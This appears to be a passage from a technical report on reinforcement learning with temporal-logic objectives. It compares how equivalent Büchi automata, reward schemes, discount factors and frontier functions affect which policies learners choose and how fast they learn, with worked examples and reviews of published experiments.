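The error bound $(1-\zeta)f$ depends on the number of accepting transitions, and equivalent automata can take different numbers of them on the same word. The choice of automaton can therefore change which policy is optimal for the reward. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows this for GF g, the simplest recurring property.

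Automaton A has one state, and its loop for g is accepting. Automaton B has two states, and each g moves it from one to the other. Only the move from the second state back to the first is accepting, so B takes an accepting transition at every second g. Both automata are deterministic and accept exactly the words with infinitely many g's.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options:

- Option X shows it 20 g's and then no more, so it always fails.
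- Option Y shows it no g's at first. With probability 0.5 it then leads to a place where the agent sees g forever, and otherwise to a place where it never sees g.

Option Y is correct, since its satisfaction probability is 0.5 and X's is 0. With either automaton, Y has a value of exactly 0.5 under the sink reward, because its failing runs contain no accepting transitions. X takes 20 accepting transitions with A and 10 with B, so its value is $1-\zeta^{20}$ with A and $1-\zeta^{10}$ with B.

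| $\zeta$ | Value of X with A | Value of X with B | Value of Y | Best choice with A | Best choice with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.50 | X | X |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 | X | Y |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Y | Y |

At $\zeta = 0.95$, a learner that maximizes its reward perfectly chooses certain failure with A and the correct option with B, even though the environment, property and reward rule are the same. The learner chooses correctly once $\zeta$ exceeds $0.5^{1/20} \approx 0.966$ with A, or $0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933$ with B.

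The two automata can still lead to opposite choices with a larger fixed $\zeta$. If option X shows $n$ g's instead of 20, with $n$ even, this happens whenever $\zeta^n < 0.5 < \zeta^{n/2}$. For $\zeta = 0.9995$, $n = 2{,}000$ is one such case. It can't happen if some policy succeeds with probability 1, because every $\zeta$ is then safe with both automata.

The drawback of B is that the learner takes longer to reach the sink. If the agent sees g forever and $\zeta = 0.95$, the learner reaches the sink after 20 g's on average with A and after 40 with B. A designer could keep A and raise $\zeta$ to $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.975$, which would give option X the same value as B does at 0.95. The average wait would then be about 39.5 g's, almost the same as with B. In this example, changing the automaton therefore has nearly the same effect as changing the parameter, although the designer may not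 have intended to change either. A program that translates formulas into automata could correctly output either A or B.

Even when a reward's best policy is correct, the choice of automaton can make that policy harder to learn. The Mungojerrie tool paper compares two nondeterministic Büchi automata for FG x ∨ GF y. With one of them, a long stretch of x's without a y may lead the learner to commit to x too early. The test model has 108 decision nodes in two long chains, and chance determines which one the agent enters. In one chain it sees many x's at first but eventually only y's, and in the other the order is reversed. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning with the better automaton reliably found a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. With the other automaton, it usually learned a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.5.

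### Paying the reward earlier

The sink makes rewards rare. At $\zeta = 0.9999$, even an episode with 80 accepting transitions has only a 0.8% chance of reaching the sink. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) found that rewards can come earlier without changing how the scheme ranks policies.

They keep the sink but give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it leads to the sink. Each accepting transition has the same probability, $1-\zeta$, of ending the run. The probability of reaching the sink is $1-\zeta$ times the expected number of accepting transitions, so the new expected reward is the old value divided by $1-\zeta$. This preserves the order of the values. In the example with $\zeta = 0.95$, option Y is now worth 10, while option X is worth 12.8 with A and 8.0 with B. The learner gets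 earlier feedback, but the two automata still lead to opposite choices.

The total reward from this scheme varies a lot between episodes. If every transition is accepting and $\zeta = 0.95$, a run collects 20 rewards on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5. Hahn and colleagues therefore remove the sink and replace the chance of stopping with a discount. The first accepting transition gives a reward of 1, the second $\zeta$, the third $\zeta^2$ and so on, and other transitions cause no discounting. The expected reward is the same, because $\zeta^i$ is the probability that a run with the sink would have survived $i$ accepting transitions. But every successful run now receives exactly $1/(1-\zeta)$, which is 20 here. However, standard learning software has to support a discount factor that varies from step to step.

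### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already developed a similar scheme with two discount factors. An accepting state earns $1-\gamma_B$, and the learner discounts everything after it by $\gamma_B$. All other states earn nothing and use a second factor, $\gamma$, which is closer to 1. Their theorem states that the value of a policy approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that

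$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0.$$

A loop with one accepting state and $n$ other states shows why the second factor must approach 1 faster. Its value $v$, measured at the accepting state, satisfies $v = 1-\gamma_B + \gamma_B\gamma^n v$, and so

$$v = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n}.$$

The loop succeeds with certainty, so $v$ should be close to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues used $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$ in their experiments. With nine other states, these settings give $v = 0.991$. If both factors were 0.99, $v$ would be 0.105, which is also the threshold at which a learner with constant rewards abandons a ten-step safe loop. The condition on the two factors keeps the discounting at the other states small compared with the discounting at accepting states.

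They tested the scheme on a 20-cell grid using the settling property with a safety requirement added: (FG a ∨ FG b) ∧ G ¬c. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. The shortest route to a safe cell has a 20% risk of entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, the learned policy took a longer route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1. The estimated satisfaction probabilities were noticeably inaccurate in two cells, where a single slip decides between a return of 1 and a return of 0.

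In a second test, the robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger, and fetch an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. Under the learned policy, the robot kept making these visits while avoiding a danger zone.

The factor $\gamma_B$ has nearly the same effect as $\zeta$, so this scheme also depends on the automaton. Suppose option X shows 70 g's instead of 20, and the learner uses Bozkurt and colleagues' settings. X is then worth about 0.51 with automaton A and 0.30 with B, while Y is worth just under 0.5 with both, so the two automata again lead to opposite choices.

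Hahn and colleagues relate the schemes in their paper on faithful and effective rewards. If a standard algorithm discounts every step by $\gamma$, and accepting transitions add a factor of $\zeta$, the combined factor at accepting transitions is $\gamma_B = \zeta\gamma$. Because $\zeta$ makes the reward faithful and $\gamma$ only helps the algorithm converge, they recommend choosing $\zeta$ first and then a suitable $\gamma$. Bozkurt and colleagues instead define $\gamma_B$ as a function of $\gamma$.

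Shao proves a similar threshold theorem for a scheme whose product state also contains a counter. If the upper limit on rewards and the discount factor are suitable, every reward-maximizing positional policy maximizes the probability of meeting the Büchi condition.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues set the discount factor for non-accepting states to 1, so the time between accepting states is not discounted. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 and discounts later rewards by $\gamma$. They call this eventual discounting. It is the same scheme that Hahn and colleagues published in 2020, except that it places the marks on states and uses $\gamma$ in place of $\zeta$.

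Their contribution to the theory is an error bound that doesn't require $\gamma$ to exceed a threshold. Let $V$ be the value of a policy, and let $O$ be the expected number of accepting states it visits on the runs that fail. For every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the scaled value $(1-\gamma)V$ differs from the satisfaction probability by at most $O\log(1/\gamma)$. They conclude that a reward-maximizing policy falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

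$$2\log(1/\gamma)\,\sup O,$$

where the supremum covers all policies. The factor of 2 isn't necessary, because the scaled value is never below the satisfaction probability. A reward-maximizing policy has a scaled value at least as high as the best satisfaction probability, so only the overestimate of that one policy matters.

The number $O$ depends on the automaton. For option X, $O$ is 20 with automaton A and 10 with B. Without the factor of 2, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 in that example requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.995 with A and 0.990 with B.

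In a finite product, the supremum is finite if the learner considers only positional policies. With infinitely many policies, it can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Suppose a robot repeats rounds until an accident stops it, and each completed round ends in an accident with probability 1 in 10,000. The robot eventually fails with probability 1, but only after 10,000 rounds on average. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this policy's scaled value is 0.990, so a learner would prefer it to one that succeeds forever with probability 0.98. If the robot can make the accident rate arbitrarily small but never zero, no $\gamma$ below 1 rules out all such policies. Voloshin and colleagues suspect that this problem is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment. They also point out that such policies look successful for a very long time.

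They address rare rewards by reusing experience. The automaton's transitions are known, so after each step the learner can work out what would have happened if the automaton had been in a different state. It stores one experience for every automaton state, including the rewards and any jumps the automaton allows. With automaton B, for instance, every g produces one stored experience with a reward, even if the automaton was in the state where g isn't accepting. This offsets part of the delay B causes.

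In their experiments, this method clearly sped up learning in every environment except a driving simulator called Carlo. The tasks included visiting two areas of a ten-by-ten grid while avoiding a third, and collecting food while a ghost chases the agent. Several environments were continuous, and there is no general way to compute a policy's satisfaction probability in such environments, so they judged success there from the learning curves and from sample trajectories of the final policies.

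### When the Bellman equation has several solutions

Setting one discount factor to 1 creates a separate problem, even when the reward ranks the policies correctly. Learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of its successors. For a fixed policy and the reward with two discount factors, it reads

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B + \gamma_B\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting} \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

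where $s'$ is the next state. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, the true value function. Xuan and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can have infinitely many if $\gamma$ is 1, a setting that several earlier papers allow, including Voloshin and colleagues'.

Their example has three states. In the first, the agent chooses between an accepting state and a non-accepting one, where it then stays forever. For the accepting state, the equation is $V = 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B V$, whose only solution is $V = 1$. For the non-accepting state, it is $V = V$, which holds for every number. The true value is 0 because the agent never earns a reward there. But $V = 2$ also solves the equation, and an agent that relied on this solution would choose the non-accepting state and fail.

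Q-learning's initial values can cause this problem. When the agent stays in the non-accepting state, each update leaves the estimate unchanged. Bozkurt and colleagues had raised this objection to the original sink reward, which has no discounting. If every estimate starts at 1, Q-learning can't lower any of them. Starting with high estimates is a common way to encourage exploration, so a designer could easily cause this failure by accident.

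Xuan and colleagues fix this by requiring a value of 0 in every end component where the policy's runs can remain without taking an accepting transition. They prove that the Bellman equation then has only one solution, the true value function. The proof first considers only the accepting states. Their values are uniquely determined because every move from one accepting state to the next is discounted by $\gamma_B$. These values and the required zeros then determine the values of all other states.

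A learner doesn't know in advance which components are rejecting, but for a fixed policy it can simply start every estimate at 0. States in a rejecting component receive updates only from one another, so their estimates stay at 0. Xuan and Wang proved that repeated Bellman updates from this starting point converge to the true values even with $\gamma = 1$. A single update may not reduce the largest error, but a sequence of updates always does. Let $m$ be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting components, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest positive transition probability. Every $m+1$ updates multiply the largest error by at most

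$$1-(1-\gamma_B)\,\varepsilon^{m}.$$

They checked this on a deterministic chain with one accepting state, two non-accepting states and $\gamma_B = 0.99$. The largest error took three updates to fall from 1 to 0.99, as the bound allows, then shrank by 1% every two updates, so reaching 0.01 takes more than 900 updates. The bound can be very weak in larger models. With $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it guarantees a reduction of only one part in a trillion every 11 updates.

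The automaton also affects this convergence. Suppose the agent sees g forever and $\gamma_B = 0.99$. With automaton A, the product has a single accepting state, and each update reduces the error by 1%. With B, the product has a second, non-accepting state, and the same reduction takes two updates. With B, a less extreme discount factor is enough to rank the two options correctly, but the values converge half as fast as with A at the same discount factor.

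These convergence results apply to a fixed policy. Xuan and Wang leave open whether they extend to Q-learning and value iteration, which change the policy as they go. A component that was accepting under the old policy may be rejecting under the new one, and its estimates are then no longer 0. Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper illustrates this with a product that has one state and two actions, an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop. Without discounting between accepting transitions, both actions have value 1, because an agent that takes the non-accepting loop once can still take the accepting one later. An agent that always picks the non-accepting loop fails, although each of its choices looks optimal. Mungojerrie avoids this by choosing at random among tied actions, so the agent keeps taking the accepting loop. A $\gamma$ slightly below 1 also breaks the tie, but at Bozkurt and colleagues'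 setting the values differ by only 0.00001, which a learner with noisy estimates can easily miss.

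## Visiting two rooms forever with several accepting sets

A patrol task has several goals that must all recur, but an ordinary Büchi automaton has only one accepting set. The usual solution is to track the rooms in a fixed order and accept once per completed round, which makes rewards rare. A generalized Büchi automaton can give each room its own accepting set, so the designer can reward each visit. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) gives these denser rewards as a reason to use several sets. However, this requires a record of which rooms the robot has already visited. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio showed in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) that training can fail if the policy has no access to this record.

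### Eight rooms, a corridor and three automata

The environment has nine locations, s₀ to s₈. The corridor is s₄, the other eight are rooms, and the robot starts in s₇. In the corridor, the robot picks a room and enters it with probability 0.9; otherwise it stays in the corridor. In a room, it picks one of four directions and moves the opposite way with probability 0.1.

Entering s₀ from the corridor produces the letter a, and entering s₈ from the corridor produces b. Entering any of the four unsafe rooms (s₂, s₃, s₅ and s₆) produces c. The task is

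GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c,

or "keep entering both s₀ and s₈ from the corridor, and never enter an unsafe room".

Three equivalent automata express this task. All three move to a trap state when they read c, and they differ only in their live (non-trap) states.

- The generalized automaton has one live state, x₀, with a loop for each letter. The a-loop belongs to one accepting set and the b-loop to another.
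- The ordinary Büchi automaton has two live states, one waiting for a and one waiting for b. Only the b that completes a round is accepting.
- The augmented automaton adds a memory vector to the generalized one, with one bit per accepting set. A visit changes the set's bit from 0 to 1, and the vector returns to (0,0) as soon as both bits would be 1. A transition is accepting only if it visits a set whose bit is still 0. This gives three live states: (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

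### The accepting frontier

Rewarding every a and every b on the generalized automaton would not work, because the robot could earn the maximum by visiting one room forever. The theorem about memoryless rewards also rules out any other fixed reward for the two loops. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) uses a reward that changes during the run.

Their accepting frontier function keeps a list of the accepting sets still to be visited. At the start, the list contains every set. Visiting a set on the list earns a reward and removes the set. When the robot visits the last remaining set, the list resets to every set except that one. In the two-room task, the first visit to s₀ earns a reward, and further visits earn nothing until the robot has been to s₈. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses the same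 function in deep reinforcement learning.

The theorem does not exclude this scheme, because the reward function has its own memory. But the learner doesn't observe the list, since its Q-table has entries only for combinations of the robot's location and the automaton's state.

### Why the robot serves only one room

As long as the robot avoids the unsafe rooms, the generalized automaton stays in x₀. The product state in the corridor is therefore always (s₄, x₀), whichever room the robot has just left. As in the earlier corridor with two doors, every positional policy picks the same room each time, so it fails and collects a reward at most once. The noise doesn't change this, because a failed move leaves the robot where it is.

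A robot that tosses a fair coin in the corridor does better. If it can return safely from both rooms, it enters each infinitely often with probability 1, and about half its visits earn a reward. In an ordinary MDP, a randomized policy can't earn more than the best positional one, but here it can, because the same move from the same product state sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning therefore doesn't apply.

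Training could look successful. If the robot keeps choosing s₀ without a reward, the estimate for s₀ falls until s₈ looks better, and the robot switches. Later, it switches back for the same reason. The changing estimates thus act as memory while learning continues, but a policy read from the finished table contains only one of the two choices.

Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give a smaller counterexample, with three locations and no noise, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*. They note that choosing at random among the actions may solve the problem when the learner uses a table. But in continuous environments, many deep learning methods train a deterministic policy, so the problem remains.

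### Training results

Oura and colleagues trained Q-learning with each of the three representations. The reward was 2, the discount factor was 0.95, and the learner explored less as it visited a state more often. They ran 100 training sessions of 1,000 episodes each.

| Representation | Live automaton states | What earns the reward | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized automaton with a separate frontier | 1 | A room still due in the current round | Fails the task |
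| Ordinary Büchi automaton | 2 | Completing a round in the fixed order | Satisfies the task |
| Generalized automaton with a memory vector | 3 | A room still due in the current round | Satisfies the task, with faster learning |

Oura and colleagues judged the speed from curves of average reward per episode. The curve for the memory vector levelled off earlier, which is the relevant evidence of speed. The heights of the curves are not comparable, because a robot that alternates between the rooms earns twice as many rewards per round with the memory vector. Oura and colleagues also report that the frontier method fails in the same way if the accepting marks are on states instead of transitions.

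The memory vector lets the robot act differently each time it reaches the corridor. When the vector is (1,0), the robot goes to s₈. When it is (0,1), the robot goes to s₀, and when it is (0,0), the robot can go to either. Adding the vector doesn't change which words the automaton accepts, as Oura and colleagues prove for augmented automata in general.

### The cost of the memory vector

With $n$ accepting sets, the ordinary automaton needs about $n$ copies of the generalized one, one for each set it might be waiting for. The memory vector can take $2^n-1$ values, since the vector with a 1 in every position is reset immediately. Oura and colleagues therefore put the ratio between the two sizes at about

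$$\frac{2^n-1}{n}.$$

The augmented automaton is 1.5 times as large for $n=2$ and 6.2 times as large for $n=5$. In an environment with 1,000 locations, a learner with five recurring goals would have up to 31,000 live product states instead of 5,000.

In return, the robot can visit the rooms in any order and earn a reward for each. A fixed order can take many more moves if it doesn't suit the environment. Suppose five rooms lie on a one-way ring, and the ordinary automaton requires them in the opposite order. Each required room is four moves from the previous one, so the robot needs 20 moves, or four laps, for a single reward. With the memory vector, it earns a reward at every move. The fixed order can also change which route the learner prefers. If a second ring visits the rooms in the automaton's order but takes 15 moves per lap, the robot earns rewards more often on that ring with the ordinary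 automaton, although it visits each room only a third as often.

Part of the ordinary automaton's disadvantage in the experiment comes from its accepting marks, which the designer can change without adding states. Instead of marking only the transition that completes a round, the designer can mark every transition that advances the automaton to the next room. The automaton advances infinitely often exactly when it completes infinitely many rounds, so it still accepts the same words. For two rooms, an alternating robot then earns a reward at every visit, as it does with the memory vector, but the automaton has two live states instead of three. Oura and colleagues did not test this variant. It helps less when the automaton expects the rooms in the wrong order. On the ring with five rooms, a reward would then come every four moves.

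Denser marks also have a drawback, because the discount factors may have to be closer to 1 to rank policies correctly, as with the two automata for GF g. Shao uses an ordinary Büchi condition, which needs no record of several sets.

### When the automaton's state determines the frontier

A year before Oura and colleagues' experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) claimed that the frontier is "time-invariant" at each automaton state. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) states more explicitly that the frontier depends only on the automaton's current state. If this were always true, the product would already contain everything the policy needs, and a memory vector would be redundant.

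The generalized automaton for the two rooms is a counterexample. It is in x₀ both after a visit to s₀, when only s₈ is due, and after a visit to s₈, when only s₀ is due.

The proof relies on a translation from LTL that builds the accepting part of the automaton from several monitors, one for each subformula that begins with G. Hasanbeig and colleagues order these subformulas so that each comes before any larger one that contains it. They then argue that the automaton checks them in this order, so its current state shows which sets are still due. If a later set were already missing from the frontier, they reason, one subformula would have to contain another in a way that violates the order. But GF a and GF b don't contain each other, so either can come first, and the robot can visit the rooms in either order. The contradiction therefore never arises.

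The claim does hold for an automaton if every path to a given state leaves the same sets due. An equivalent generalized automaton for the two-room task can have this property. It has a starting state and two states that record which room the robot entered last. If that room was s₀, only s₈ is due, and vice versa. A positional policy can then alternate between the rooms, and the frontier reward works without a memory vector. Oura and colleagues say the frontier method needs this kind of manual refinement here. With three rooms, recording the last one is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the robot has already visited one of the others in the current round.

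The learner can also get the missing information from the environment. On an open grid, a robot can follow a loop that passes through both target regions and uses different cells in each direction. The robot's location then determines which region comes next, so a positional policy succeeds even with a single live automaton state. The corridor prevents this because the robot has to leave the same location in two different directions.

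Such loops may explain why the frontier method did well in its creators' tests. In 2018, Hasanbeig and colleagues tried it on Sadigh and colleagues' five-by-five grid, which also has two recurring goals. They report that it produced the same trajectories after 50 iterations as the Rabin method did after 600. In the 2019 experiments by Hasanbeig and colleagues, a robot on a ten-by-ten grid had to keep photographing a target and visiting a user, among other requirements. With reliable movements and a five-state automaton, it learned a policy that satisfied the requirements with probability 1 in about 30 minutes and 260,000 episodes. These results show that the method can work with several recurring goals, but they don't support the general claim about the frontier.

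### Embedding the frontier in the automaton

Cai and colleagues keep the frontier but make it part of the automaton's state, so the learner sees both. Like Oura and colleagues, they prove that this doesn't change which words the automaton accepts.

Cai and colleagues also provide a stronger guarantee than Oura and colleagues, who prove that, for a discount factor close enough to 1, the learner finds a policy with a positive satisfaction probability if one exists. That policy may not maximize the probability, a problem Oura and colleagues leave to future work. Cai and colleagues replace the constant reward with Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, which has two discount factors, and set them to 0.99 and 0.9999. They conclude that, as both factors approach 1, reward-maximizing policies also maximize the satisfaction probability.

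The proof contains an incorrect intermediate theorem, which states that the expected reward approaches the probability of ever visiting one of the accepting sets. If a policy visits each set once and never again, this probability is 1 for every set, but the expected reward approaches 0.

The conclusion can be proved more directly. Once the frontier is part of the state, a run earns infinitely many rewards exactly when it visits every accepting set infinitely often. The run can earn a second reward from the same set only after the frontier resets, which requires a visit to every other set. The rewarded visits therefore form a single accepting set, as in an ordinary Büchi automaton, so Bozkurt and colleagues' theorem applies.

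This argument requires resetting the frontier as soon as it becomes empty, as Cai and colleagues describe in their text. Their formula instead resets it at the next accepting visit, and that visit earns no reward. Under the formula as written, a robot that alternates between two rooms would earn rewards in only one of them after the first round, and the embedded automaton would reject a run that satisfies the task.

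In their simulations, a robot had to keep visiting three base stations while avoiding obstacles. Across 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, learning converged faster with the embedded frontier than with an ordinary limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. They also trained a simulated TurtleBot on an office task with five recurring destinations. The resulting policy avoided a corridor where the robot might have slipped into a forbidden room.

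The three-station task also worked on larger grids, but the state counts in the paper understate the size of the product. For a grid with 225 cells, Cai and colleagues list 450 product states, or two per cell. That count matches one live state and one trap state per cell, but it leaves out the frontier, which can take seven values with three stations. With the frontier included, the live part of the product alone could have up to 1,575 states.

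## Balancing a cart-pole with three equivalent automata

When the product contains everything a correct policy needs, the learner still has to find that policy. Some automata make this search much harder than others, even if they accept the same words and have the same best policy. Hahn and colleagues showed this in their paper on good-for-MDPs automata by training the same learner with three equivalent automata.

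The learner controlled a cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. The property was

((FG x) ∨ (GF y)) ∧ G safe,

where *safe* means that the pole is upright and the cart is on the track. On the left two thirds of the track, the label alternates between x and y at every step. On the right third the label is always y, but the cart has to cross a barrier to get there, and the crossing fails with probability 1/3. The best policy is therefore to balance the pole on the left forever, since y keeps recurring there. A cart that crosses the barrier succeeds with probability at most 2/3.

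The three automata differ in how the learner chooses between the two ways to succeed:

- A limit-deterministic automaton (LDBA) with four states lets the learner wait and then commit, once and for all, either to x at every step or to y infinitely often.
- A slim automaton with eight states offers at most two options per step.
- A handmade automaton with four states lets the learner guess that only x's will follow, and guess again later if a y proves it wrong. Hahn and colleagues call this automaton forgiving.

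They trained a neural network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, the learning rate was 0.0003 and the discount factor was 0.99. All settings were the same for the three automata. The extended version of the paper averages the learning curves over three runs, and the published version over ten.

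Hahn and colleagues plot mean reward over a million time steps but don't give a table of final success probabilities. They write that the curves "underline the importance of choosing the right automaton", and conclude from their experiments that automata beyond the limit-deterministic kind may significantly benefit learning. However, the cart-pole experiment doesn't show what causes the differences, because the automata differ in several ways at once.

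Hahn and colleagues start their explanation with early training, when a learner acts at random, including in the choices it makes for the automaton. If random choices rarely produce an accepting run, the learner can behave perfectly in the environment and still receive no reward. They identify three properties that make random choices more likely to succeed, and built a small test problem for each.

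### Fewer options per choice

The first property is a low branching degree, which means that the automaton offers few options at a time. If a run succeeds only when the learner makes $k$ particular choices, and each choice has $m$ equally likely options, then random choices succeed with probability

$$m^{-k}.$$

For five choices, this is 1/32 with two options and 1/3,125 with five.

The test problem for branching is called milk. A counter starts at 12 and falls by one at every step until it reaches 0, where it stays. The agent has only one action, so the automaton's choices are the only thing it has to learn. Four of the five labels, p₀ to p₃, hold while the counter is above 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The fifth, p₄, holds when the counter is 0. The property is that at least one label eventually holds forever:

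FG p₀ ∨ FG p₁ ∨ FG p₂ ∨ FG p₃ ∨ FG p₄.

(The paper's appendix prints "and" instead of "or", but this must be a misprint. No run could satisfy that version, because p₀ and p₄ never hold together.)

Only p₄ ends up holding forever, so the learner has to ignore the other labels until the counter reaches 0. Suppose the LDBA lets it either wait or commit to any label that currently holds. The learner then has five options at each of the first nine steps, followed by four, three and two. If it chooses at random, the probability that it is still waiting when the counter reaches 0 is

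$$\frac{1}{5^9 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2} = \frac{1}{46{,}875{,}000}.$$

With at most two options at each of the twelve steps, the probability is at least $2^{-12}$, or 1/4,096.

The slim automaton needs 275 states to keep the number of options this low, because several labels can hold at the same time. The LDBA has seven. Since the counter has 13 values, the product has up to 3,575 states with the slim automaton and up to 91 with the LDBA. Yet with the same settings, the learner found the optimal policy with the slim automaton but not with the LDBA.

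Besides branching, another reason may be that the slim automaton delays the learner's first choice until there is some evidence of success, which is the second property on Hahn and colleagues' list.

### Fewer chances to jump too early

A cautious automaton gives the learner fewer opportunities to make a wrong choice on the same word. For example, an LDBA for FG p may allow a jump to its accepting part whenever it reads p. If p alternates between true and false many times before it stays true, most of these jumps are mistakes. The slim construction allows the jump only after reading p twice in a row.

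The test problem, oddChocolates, has five boxes with 12 chocolates each. At every step, the agent picks a box and takes one chocolate, or nothing if the box is empty. The property is FG odd, where *odd* means the total number of chocolates left is odd. The total starts at 60 and alternates between even and odd at every step until a box is empty. To succeed, the agent must empty a box, make the total odd, and then keep picking an empty box.

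The fastest way is to take all 12 chocolates from the same box, then one from another, which leaves 47. Along the way, the total is odd six times, at 59, 57, 55, 53, 51 and 49. An LDBA that allows a jump at every odd total gives the learner six chances to jump too early, and if it does, the next chocolate makes the run fail. A learner that tosses a coin each time avoids all six mistakes with probability 1/64. One that also picks boxes at random has even worse odds, because it usually takes much longer to empty a box. The slim automaton has no jump during this phase, since the total is never odd twice in a row.

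The slim automaton has four states, and the LDBA, which Hahn and colleagues describe as optimized for size, has three. The boxes have 371,293 possible combinations of contents, so the fourth state can add that many states to the product. Under the same settings, the agent still reliably learned an optimal policy with the slim automaton, but not with the smaller LDBA. The slim automaton is also limit-deterministic in this case, so even two limit-deterministic automata for the same property can differ in how easy they are to learn from.

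### Mistakes that can be undone

The third property, forgiveness, is the ability to recover from a wrong choice. In an LDBA, every jump is final. The handmade automaton for (FG x) ∨ (GF y) offers a choice whenever it reads an x without a y, so a learner can guess any number of times that only x's will follow, and the run can still be accepting if y keeps recurring.

In the third test problem, called forgiveness, the early labels mislead the learner about how to satisfy the property. The right first action leads the agent into one of two chains, each with probability 1/2, while the other action leads to a dead end half of the time. In the first chain, the agent sees only x for about 50 steps on average. After that, x never appears again, but the agent can make y recur by repeating the right action. In the second chain, it sees only y for about 50 steps and then reaches a place where it can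 keep seeing x forever. An optimal policy satisfies the property with probability 1.

The first chain shows how bad random choices can be. Suppose a learner with the LDBA tosses a coin at every x to decide whether to wait or to commit to x. The agent leaves the chain after five random events, each of which has probability 0.1 per step, and then one more step. At each event, the probability that the learner is still waiting falls by a factor of

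$$\frac{0.1 \cdot 0.5}{1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.5} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

The last step halves the probability, so the learner gets through the chain without a wrong commitment with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^5$, or about one in 322,000. With the forgiving automaton, wrong guesses do no lasting harm because the agent can still make y recur afterwards.

The slim automaton lets a learner recover from only one of the two mistakes. Before its irreversible jump, it accepts runs in which y recurs, and after the jump it accepts runs in which x holds forever. A learner that predicts y will recur can still jump when the labels settle on x, but one that jumps too early can't go back. Hahn and colleagues report that the slim automaton's results fell between those of the LDBA and the forgiving automaton.

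The comparison in the Mungojerrie tool paper used the same formula and supports these findings, but it comes from the same researchers, who again designed the model to mislead the learner.

### Size is a poor guide to learning speed

In milk and oddChocolates, the learner did better with the larger automaton. This contradicts the common assumption that smaller automata speed up learning. For example, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2024) says that LDBAs typically have fewer states than deterministic Rabin automata, "which can further accelerate learning". Fewer states do help a tabular learner by leaving it fewer values to estimate, but an automaton may be small because it requires the learner to guess.

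The 11-state automaton that Weinhuber and colleagues built for "infinitely often, an a followed by a b ten steps later" illustrates the trade-off. To complete the pattern, the learner has to start counting at the right a and then choose to continue nine times in a row. If it makes each of these ten choices at random with equal odds, an attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024.

This automaton lets the learner try again after every failure, so a learner that chooses at random will eventually earn a reward if the pattern keeps recurring, but it may wait a long time. A deterministic automaton recognizes the pattern every time, but the learner has to gather experience in many more states. Always making the choices at random, as Weinhuber and colleagues' theory allows, gives the correct satisfaction probability but doesn't make rewards more frequent.

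Weinhuber and colleagues' general reduction method also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the learner still has as many options at each step. For one test formula, the method reduced a slim automaton from 1,277 states to 146. They measured the number of states and the time needed to construct the automata. They expect smaller automata to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but they didn't train a learner to check.

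Other recent work mostly keeps the type of automaton fixed and improves something else. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) uses LDBAs from the tool Rabinizer 4 and designs the product and the reward to speed up learning. Shao also adopts LDBAs, arguing that Rabin automata and general Büchi automata each cause difficulties for reinforcement learning. This work neither confirms nor contradicts the cart-pole result.

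The evidence therefore shows that the choice of automaton can decide whether training succeeds, but is too limited to show how often it does. Hahn and colleagues designed the three small problems to expose particular weaknesses, and they used one fixed group of settings for the comparisons in milk and oddChocolates. Longer training or more exploration might have helped the smaller automata. Hahn and colleagues also had no general method for constructing forgiving automata, so they made theirs by hand. They suggest that simulation, which they use to prove that automata are good-for-MDPs, could help automate the construction.

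### Rewarding progress through the automaton

A designer can also keep the automaton and give the learner extra rewards for making progress through it, which is a form of reward shaping. But the learner may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the task.

Suppose the task is to see an a followed immediately by a b, infinitely often. The automaton waits for an a, then accepts if the next letter is b and otherwise goes back to waiting. A designer gives a reward of 1 for accepting and a bonus of 1 for every a that moves the automaton forward. One route completes the pattern once every ten steps and earns an average of 0.2 per step. Another route alternates between a and c forever. It never completes the pattern but earns an average of 0.5 per step, so the learner prefers it.

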